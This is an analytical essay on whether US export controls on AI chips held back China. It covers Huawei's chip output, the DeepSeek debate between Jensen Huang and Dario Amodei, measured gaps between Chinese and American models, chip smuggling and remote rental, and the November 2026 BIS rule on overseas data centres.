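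Huawei's Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). Huawei says the chip is about twice as powerful as its predecessor. It would roughly match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 about four and a half years after the H100 began shipping.

Huawei is more competitive when it connects many chips into one system. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips.

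| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 (GB200) | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300,000 trillion | 180,000 trillion | 1.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 times |
| Estimated power use | 560 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 times |

Huawei's system is more powerful on paper, but it uses about 2.3 times as much energy for the same arithmetic. Huang said in Taipei that this matters little in China, and he seems to be right. The extra electricity costs about $220,000 a year at eight cents a kilowatt-hour, while the 384 chips would cost $7.7 million at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT.

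Huang's critics accept that many weaker chips can do the work of fewer good ones. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that total computing power is what matters, meaning the quality of the chips multiplied by their number. Some of that power is lost in practice, and larger systems lose more. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, less than its specifications suggest. In the 8,192-chip system that Huawei planned to ship in late 2026, distant chips share connections that can become congested, so programmers must keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

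China's shortage of chips is a much bigger problem than electricity or networking. Matching Nvidia's output for 2026 would take about 45 million Ascend 950s, some 30 times as many as Huawei is likely to make. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even on generous assumptions Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks. China can compensate for weaker chips by using more of them in one or several data centres, but it can't produce enough to do so across the whole country.

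### What would have happened anyway

Beijing has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the chip self-sufficiency drive it began in 2014. The goal was for domestic production to meet 70% of China's chip demand by 2025, but it reached about 30%, according to CSIS. One can read this as showing that money alone did not work until the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers. It also shows that China already had a large chip industry, with factories and engineers ready to use any opportunity.

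Some of China's effort to build its own chip industry before 2022 was a reaction to American policy. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, the year Washington put the company on the Entity List. By May 2021, more than 800 staff at the memory maker YMTC had been working for two years to remove American technology from its supply chain, according to CSIS. The growth from these efforts would have happened without the 2022 rule, but perhaps not without any American controls.

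### Studies of Chinese companies

Economists have tried to isolate the effect by comparing Chinese companies affected by American restrictions with similar ones that were not. The cleanest comparison uses an older rule, which BIS proposed in 2006 to restrict 77 categories of goods with military uses. BIS dropped 18 of those categories before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the ones BIS dropped.

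Companies affected by the 2007 rule raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the related technologies. That supports Huang, since Huawei's position resembles those suppliers'. But a company can patent a substitute for an imported component without being able to manufacture it in quantity, and nothing in the 2007 rule was as hard to replace as an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

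*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched 182 Chinese companies on the US Entity List with similar unlisted ones and found that listing cut patents by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) used data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending.

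Two studies of companies on China's stock markets found the opposite. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research intensity rose by 16.58% in the year after companies were added to the US Entity List. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found increases in patents and research spending. Publicly traded companies tend to be larger and better financed, which may explain part of the disagreement.

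Research intensity is also a tricky measure because it usually means research spending divided by revenue. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing reduced revenue by 58% and employment by 33%, without making companies noticeably more likely to become insolvent. If a company lost 58% of its revenue and kept its research budget unchanged, its research intensity would more than double even if it invented nothing new.

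Researchers agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, and Albertson and colleagues cite evidence that Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones. So restrictions seem to hurt the companies they cut off and help the domestic companies that can fill the gap. Huawei has been in both positions. It lost legal access to TSMC's best factories, then gained Nvidia's customers after 2022. No study separates the two effects for AI chips.

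### The case on each side

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell make the strongest case that the controls backfired. They accept that China lost access to the best chips and equipment in the short run. But they think the controls got Chinese buyers, chipmakers and toolmakers to work together, which decades of Chinese industrial policy had not done. They point to Chinese advances in packaging and in alternative kinds of lithography, and warn that any American advantage may be temporary.

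Huawei's long-term plan fits this argument. The company intends to stack two layers of circuits because it can't print finer ones. The controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Still, the first stacked Ascend chip isn't due until 2030, and Nvidia expects to ship a stacked chip with much finer circuits in 2028.

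McGuire disagrees, and cites Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work. He argues that its chips are falling further behind Nvidia's and that it can't make enough of them to compensate. In December 2025, he calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, which he thought unrealistically high, it would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei did make about that many, so he had underestimated its output, but his calculation already allowed for that number. In a Hudson Institute analysis, David Feith also credits the controls with much of the widening gap.

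McGuire's comparison with Nvidia doesn't quite refute Huang's claim that Chinese companies developed faster than they otherwise would have. They could have done so and still fallen behind if Nvidia improved faster. Huang is probably right about sales and toolmaking, where Chinese companies gained customers they had failed to win for years, but he is probably wrong about the chips themselves. Huawei could have made better Ascend chips in larger numbers with unrestricted access to foreign factories, memory and equipment, though it might have struggled to sell them against Nvidia's.

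This also weakens Huang's argument for selling more Nvidia chips to hold Huawei back. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales would take little business from it and would add a great deal to China's total computing power. McGuire considered exports of 3 million H200s in a year, which would provide more than three times the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

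The balance could change as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI modeled an optimistic case in which China's HBM capacity rises eighteenfold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, at least half of what Nvidia was on course to make in 2026.

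## Whether the controls held back Chinese AI models

Huang said in Taipei that Nvidia had given up a lot of revenue in China "and nothing changed", because Chinese researchers were still doing AI research. They certainly were, but the quality of a model depends heavily on computing power, and China is short of it, since Huawei makes only a few per cent as much as Nvidia. By late 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by two to eight months, depending on the test. The controls probably caused part of that gap, but we can't tell how much from its size.

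### How a shortage of chips would show

A lab that is short of chips keeps working, but it has to choose between training its next model, testing new ideas and serving its customers. Testing is the easiest of these to cut, and the cuts are the hardest for outsiders to see because labs don't publish lists of the ideas they skipped. Before a big training run, researchers try many ideas on small models and keep the ones that help. With half as many chips, they can try about half as many ideas.

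Outsiders can estimate the size of the training runs. Epoch AI lists estimates for some well-known models, along with their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. In this table, training size is in units of a trillion trillion arithmetic operations.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | February 2025 | 33 | 141.6 |
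| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek (China) | May 2025 | 4.0 | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

The Chinese runs are much smaller. OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. But bigger runs do not guarantee better models. Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much computing as GPT-5 and scored lower. (Epoch AI calls its estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.)

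DeepSeek also ran short of computing power when demand rose. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1 made it famous, the company stopped letting developers add money to their accounts because it did not have enough servers. That alone is weak evidence about the effect of export controls, since American companies run short too. In the Taipei session, according to the Tom's Hardware transcript, Huang said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that his company's GPUs were "melting" from overwork. But OpenAI was waiting for factories to make more chips, while DeepSeek could not legally buy the best ones.

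Chinese AI companies have described shortages of chips or computing power as a constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories could devote enormous computing power to next-generation research, while his team used most of its computing power to meet demand. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less.

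Chinese executives' public statements about a chip shortage are fairly good evidence that it is real. Beijing wants the world to believe that China can manage without American chips, so executives gain little favour at home by saying otherwise. They can still have reasons to exaggerate. For instance, a shortage gives Tencent a respectable explanation for spending less.

Estimates of each country's share of computing power are rougher. In a 2025 dataset of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that about 75% of their total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese companies have good reason to hide clusters of smuggled chips. It also recorded where the chips were rather than who was using them, and Chinese companies rent computing abroad. The estimate of a tenth that Dwarkesh Patel put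 to Huang was for new production. China's share of installed chips can stay higher for a while because old chips keep working.

### DeepSeek as evidence for both sides

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could build such a good model cheaply on restricted hardware, nobody would need so many chips.

DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and it published unusually full details of how it trained that one. It used 2,048 H800s, the slowed-down chips that Nvidia had made for China, for a little under two months, at a cost of about $6 million if it had rented them. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each piece of text it processes, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces. Training takes about six operations per weight per piece, so:

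**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 trillion trillion operations**

That is almost exactly Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 for V3, which suggests that DeepSeek described the final run honestly.

The American rules affected how DeepSeek's engineers used their chips. To cope with the H800's slow links, they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, and wrote low-level code to keep the rest busy while data was moving. They would have needed some of this with H100s too, but probably less.

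Huang called DeepSeek's R1 model "a gift to the world" and said that Chinese researchers would build amazing AI "no matter what", so the United States should want them to build it on Nvidia's chips. R1 shows that the controls had not stopped China from making an excellent model, but it does not show that DeepSeek could have made it without Nvidia's chips.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew the opposite lesson from the same model. A few days after the release of R1, Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that it made the controls more important. His argument goes roughly like this:

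1. The cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling, by his guess about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the best American models, by about a factor of two in training cost. One would therefore expect it to cost about eight times less than American models from a year earlier, and it was on that trend at best.
2. DeepSeek was not starved of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth about $1 billion, which Amodei guessed was within two or three times what the big American laboratories had.
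3. Cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training better models.
4. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. China might smuggle tens of thousands, but hiding purchases worth tens of billions of dollars is much harder.

Amodei also explained why R1 had come so soon after o1, the OpenAI model it resembled. DeepSeek and OpenAI were both using a new training method, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and had so far spent little on it. At that stage, spending an extra million dollars improved a model a great deal, so several companies could produce good models. He expected this to end as everyone spent more.

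If DeepSeek had nearly as many chips as some American laboratories, the controls had not yet held it back much. Amodei, who supports the controls, replied that the reported mix of chips showed that the rules were tightening. The mix included H100s, which could only have been smuggled, H800s from before the 2023 ban, and H20s, which were still legal at the time. He reasoned that without effective controls, DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. He admitted that he could not be certain of the 50,000 figure. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules.

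If Amodei was right about the chips, R1 is weak evidence that China could manage under tight controls, because DeepSeek had not really faced them. It also doesn't show that the controls worked, because a company they were supposed to slow down had come close to the frontier.

In Taipei, Huang told a reporter that DeepSeek's R1 model had increased the computing that AI needs by "maybe 100 to 1000 times", because a reasoning model works through many steps before answering. He was reassuring people who feared that demand for Nvidia's chips would fall. But if he was right, a shortage of chips would hurt China more after R1 than before, which fits poorly with his view that losing Nvidia's chips had changed nothing.

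### Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons

The disagreement became personal. Huang suggested that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thought only his company should be building AI, and Amodei accused him of an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

In January 2026, after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Bloomberg TV that the decision was "crazy". He compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and then bragging that Boeing had made the casings, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China*. He made the same comparison around that time in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where, according to dev.ua, he wrote that the United States had no reason to give China's AI industry a "giant boost" while China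 was several years behind in mass-producing chips.

In his April interview with Patel, Huang called the comparison "lunacy", said that treating China as an enemy was a bad strategy, and said that China already had the chips and computing power for major AI development, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. Tom's Hardware reported that he rejected the comparison again in a talk to Stanford students, saying it made no sense.

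The point about Boeing is the best part of Amodei's analogy. If a product is dangerous in the buyer's hands, it doesn't help much that an American company made money from it or that the buyer now depends on American parts. Huang needs to answer this objection to defend his argument about keeping the world on American platforms, and he doesn't answer it by calling the comparison lunacy.

But the analogy is poor in other ways. A first nuclear weapon changes a country's position enormously, while China already has millions of AI chips and would be adding to them. Most of the extra chips would serve chatbots, shopping sites and factories. Amodei would probably reply that AI has a threshold too, somewhere in the millions of advanced chips, and that China has not reached it. Nobody knows whether that threshold exists, so the comparison mainly persuades people who already expect AI to become that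 powerful soon.

Huang's claim that China has enough computing power is also hard to reconcile with his guess of a $50 billion Chinese market, since companies wouldn't spend that much on more computing power if they already had enough.

Huang and Amodei both have money at stake. Nvidia would sell more chips to China if the controls were lifted. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and it buys chips from the same limited supply that Chinese companies would buy from. Amodei wrote in his DeepSeek essay that the controls were "not a way to duck the competition", but they would still help his company.

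### How far behind Chinese models were in 2026

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by counting the months between a new Chinese model's release and the release of the first American model that did equally well. The result depends on which tests they use and which models they compare.

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

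The US government's figure for the spring of 2026 was close to that average. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. It borrowed a method that psychologists use to score exams. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

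CAISI estimated each model's ability from the results of many models on many tasks, using a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

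The overall score combines results that varied a lot by task. In mathematics the two models were nearly level, with DeepSeek at 96% to 97% and GPT-5.5 at 96% to 100%, though scores that high leave little room for a difference to appear. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, which CAISI built and has not published, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with models only about two months old. Companies choose tests that suit their models, and questions from public tests can leak into training data. CAISI also has an interest in the result, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. But outside researchers have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and put models with downloadable weights 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests, but 4 to 6 months behind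 on public ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests a smaller gap two months later. The Beijing company Z.ai released the model in June 2026, and CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. It beat the leading American models in a ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI found that K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning software flaws into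 working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. On 41 browser flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so on 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

Even that gap may not have lasted. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, The Next Web reported that the new model scored 81% on a hacking test where K3 had scored 33%, although Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the new model's training. K3's score is nearly identical to its earlier one, which suggests that this was the same test. If so, Moonshot had passed the July average of the top American models within about three months.

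K3.1 Pro also had the smallest measured gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long before the release of a model's weights a proprietary model had first matched or beaten its score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The weights of K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score of 337. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, then scored 368.

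| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka, July 2026 release | Kimi K3 and the first proprietary model to match it | 95 days |
| Raschka, November 2026 release | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

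Some of the difference between the eight-month and two-month lags in the table comes from the method, because Raschka used a different index from CAISI's, without its private tests. On his measure, though, the lag has fallen from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 and then 64. On a different index by the same testing firm, K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

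Raschka compared open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. His chart omits Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which launched in mid-November, because Alibaba did not release its weights. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba claimed the model rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If independent tests confirm this, the gap between the countries is smaller than Raschka's figure. But American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, and counting those would widen the gap.

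Other measures give a similar range. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in score about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a gap of only 2.7% between the top Chinese and American models. That percentage is hard to interpret because a few points near the top of a test can separate models that are months apart.

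Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, because AI does not improve at a steady speed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of task each could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. In November the testing group METR reported that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. At that speed, a lag of just under three months would reflect the same difference in ability. Some of the apparent catching up may just be faster progress by everyone.

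### Why the gap can't settle the argument

Several things besides the controls affect the measured gap. One is that Chinese laboratories have become very efficient. In Epoch AI's figures, the updated DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after Claude's release, with about an eighth of the training computation. If the computing needed for a given quality falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, an eightfold saving should take about 18 months, much longer than DeepSeek took. The index scores are uncertain by two or three points, so the match may not be exact, but this uncertainty is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

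CAISI's results show the same improvement in running costs. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more to run than American ones and performed worse. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. He also thought closed models tended to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. In his original post, *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he wrote that the long-run outcome depended more on economics than on ability. A laboratory needs revenue to pay for bigger models, and it needs chips to serve the customers who provide the revenue.

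Distillation may explain part of the efficiency. A developer collects answers from a strong model and uses them to train another, which can then learn from good examples without having to discover them. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this and other cases from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it many times.

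An American official told Reuters that Washington considered large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered as well. The official has a reason to prefer his explanation, because it would mean the chip controls are working and China is getting round them by copying, and the developers' side has the opposite reason. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how many months it has taken off the gap.

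If distillation helps a lot, it helps explain how the gap can be small despite a severe chip shortage. A follower can stay close to a leader by learning from the leader's answers, which takes much less computing than working them out itself. But it can't easily pass the leader that way. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. So the controls could have denied China the chance to lead without making it fall much further behind.

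Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad also give Chinese laboratories more computing power than the rules allow. Any small gap between Chinese and American models may therefore exist because enforcement is weak, rather than because losing the chips does little harm.

Export controls take time to affect AI models, because a chip can stay useful for years after its sale is banned. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s in late 2024, more than a year after BIS had restricted them. When Huang spoke in May 2025, the best Chinese models were still trained largely on chips that had been legal or easy to get, so most of the controls' effect could not yet have reached them.

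Supporters of the controls can't use this excuse indefinitely. Amodei predicted in January 2025 that the gap in chips would grow greatly with the next generation of clusters, and he was right, judging by the figures for Chinese chip production. But by Raschka's measure the gap between released models has not widened since then, and CAISI's results don't show it widening either. Two more years of falling behind in hardware should have had a clearer effect on the models if computing power mattered as much as he thought.

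Some gap would exist even without the controls. American companies led before October 2022, and they attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the latest year of Stanford's index. Chips and money don't guarantee a good model either. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for, but its Ergo model, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 175 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than the leading Chinese model.

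If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, doubling a Chinese laboratory's computing power would let it reach a given level of capability about six months sooner. That would close most or all of the gap on any of the 2026 measures. But the comparison of R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that computing power matters less than this rough estimate implies, at least for a laboratory following others, so the benefit of more chips would probably have been smaller.

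The controls very likely held back Chinese AI models at least somewhat, given how sharply the asking price of H200 servers in mainland China had risen by October 2026. Chinese companies had by then used both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips for years, and they knew better than Huang or Amodei what the better chips were worth to them.

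## Smuggled chips, rented computing abroad and the rule of November 2026

Many Chinese researchers used Nvidia's restricted chips despite the controls. Some companies bought smuggled chips, and others rented chips in foreign data centres, which was mostly legal until November 2026. In Taipei, Huang argued as if the controls had kept these chips from Chinese researchers, who made do with something worse.

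Export controls can also fail in this way, but Huang did not mention it. A few days before he called the controls a failure, he told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Leakage would have been an awkward argument for him, because the obvious remedy for Chinese companies getting round the controls is better enforcement, and Huang wanted to loosen them.

### Buying and renting

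In diversion, a company in a country that may import Nvidia's chips buys some and says it will use them there, but the chips themselves end up in China. This has been illegal since 2022 and normally requires someone along the way to lie about the real customer.

Remote access lets a Chinese company train a model without anyone having to ship chips to China or lie. The company sends its data and programs to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, where the chips train the model, and gets the trained model back as a file.

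The law firm Wiley explained why this was legal in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS controls the export of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing time receives none of these. This reasoning made sense when cloud computing mostly meant websites and office software, but an AI company wants chips only for their computing power, which renting also provides.

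In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train a model for weapons or military intelligence. But ordinary commercial customers could rent freely. A seller needed a licence to supply H100s to Alibaba's own data centre in Malaysia, and in January 2026 BIS kept its policy of normally refusing one. Yet a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to Alibaba without anyone needing a licence.

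The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in June 2025. Engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with training data on hard drives. They used it to build a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips, and renting the servers was not smuggling.

### How many chips got through

There are no public records of how many chips are smuggled, so the number has to be estimated. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is wide because the estimate relied largely on public reports of individual cases, which can't establish a precise total. The Financial Times reviewed contracts and company filings, spoke to people in the trade, and reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted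 Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has a much larger estimate. On 12 November 2026, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. (Dylan Patel runs the firm and is not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) The figure excludes the weakened chips that Nvidia designed to fit the American rules, and comes from a model that tracks the production and destination of every AI chip. SemiAnalysis sells access to the model and did not show how it arrived at the number, so outsiders can't easily check it.

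The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on the type of chip. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. The same power would run only about 745,000 Blackwell chips in Nvidia's newer NVL72 racks, which hold 72 chips each and draw about 145 kilowatts. But those chips would do as much arithmetic as about 1.9 million H100s, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling.

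Either way, the quantity is enormous for China. If SemiAnalysis is right, smugglers have probably supplied more computing power than Huawei will make in all of 2026. The smuggled chips would still amount to only 5% to 8% of Nvidia's expected output for the year.

SemiAnalysis's estimate casts doubt on an argument by Dario Amodei, who supports the controls, that purchases worth tens of billions of dollars would be very hard to hide. At $30,000 each, 1.1 million H100s cost $33 billion. Either the estimate is far too high, or buyers hid purchases on that scale.

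Smuggling also complicates Huang's account of Nvidia's losses. It usually begins with what looks like an ordinary sale to a permitted customer, and Nvidia gets paid for that sale. Nvidia may therefore have recorded some of the business that Huang said it had lost in China as sales to other countries.

### What prosecutors have found

Court cases can show only a minimum amount of smuggling, but the evidence behind them is better than the evidence behind the estimates. The early cases were fairly small. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals in California with shipping chips worth tens of millions of dollars. In November it charged four people in Florida, alleging that they had sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China and had tried to send newer ones.

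In a bigger case, prosecutors in Texas announced on 8 December 2025 that a businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. On the same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Hsu had still broken the law because he had no licence, but Trump's decision made it harder to argue that the H200 was too dangerous for China to have.

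In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, but did not charge the company. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of a scheme, and that at least $510 million worth had gone to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. If the allegation is true, these shipments took place around the time Huang said in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion.

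Even with the full $2.5 billion included, these cases total less than a tenth of the $33 billion implied by SemiAnalysis's figure. Prosecutors may have caught only a small part of the trade, or the trade may be smaller than SemiAnalysis estimates. More cases will probably follow, since investigations take years. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

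### Nvidia's position

Nvidia says that it follows the law and that smuggled chips are a bad buy. In June 2026 Huang called data centres built on them a "dead end". A year earlier the company had said that data centres need repairs, software updates and technical help, which it provides only for chips that customers obtained legitimately.

This argument has some merit, especially for the largest training clusters, where one faulty part can hold up thousands of chips. But Chinese buyers don't seem to think the chips are worthless. In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen that repaired restricted Nvidia chips, and in October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking several times the normal price for servers with Blackwell chips.

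Huang's point doesn't apply to rented chips, because a legitimate data centre in Malaysia gets Nvidia's full support whoever its customers are. Patel and colleagues go further and call it an open secret that Nvidia works directly with Chinese laboratories on open-source software and on making models run well on its chips. They add that the laboratories use Blackwell chips and that Nvidia knows this. The laboratories could rent these abroad without any smuggling. But their use of Blackwells fits badly with Huang's fear that the controls had driven Chinese developers off Nvidia's platform, since some of the best developers were apparently still using it.

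### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a 132-page rule meant to end large-scale renting, and it took effect three days later. Wiley called the rule "long-awaited". Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had resigned a few days earlier. The scandal may well have sped up the rule, but work on it had probably begun before the scandal.

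The rule does not forbid anyone to sell computing time. BIS had said since 2009 that cloud computing was outside its rules, so it attached the new restriction to the chips instead. Under the rule, as Morrison Foerster summarised it, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows two things:

- The data centre will provide computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
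- The amount will exceed 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", which is the total processing performance of the chips involved, added together.

If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later switches to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, for which the owner or operator needs a licence. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers, even though some other American controls exempt products with only a small share of American parts.

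The limit also applies across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work and copy data between them as if they were one. Otherwise an operator could stay under the limit by splitting a big cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites check whether BIS would count them together, and consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

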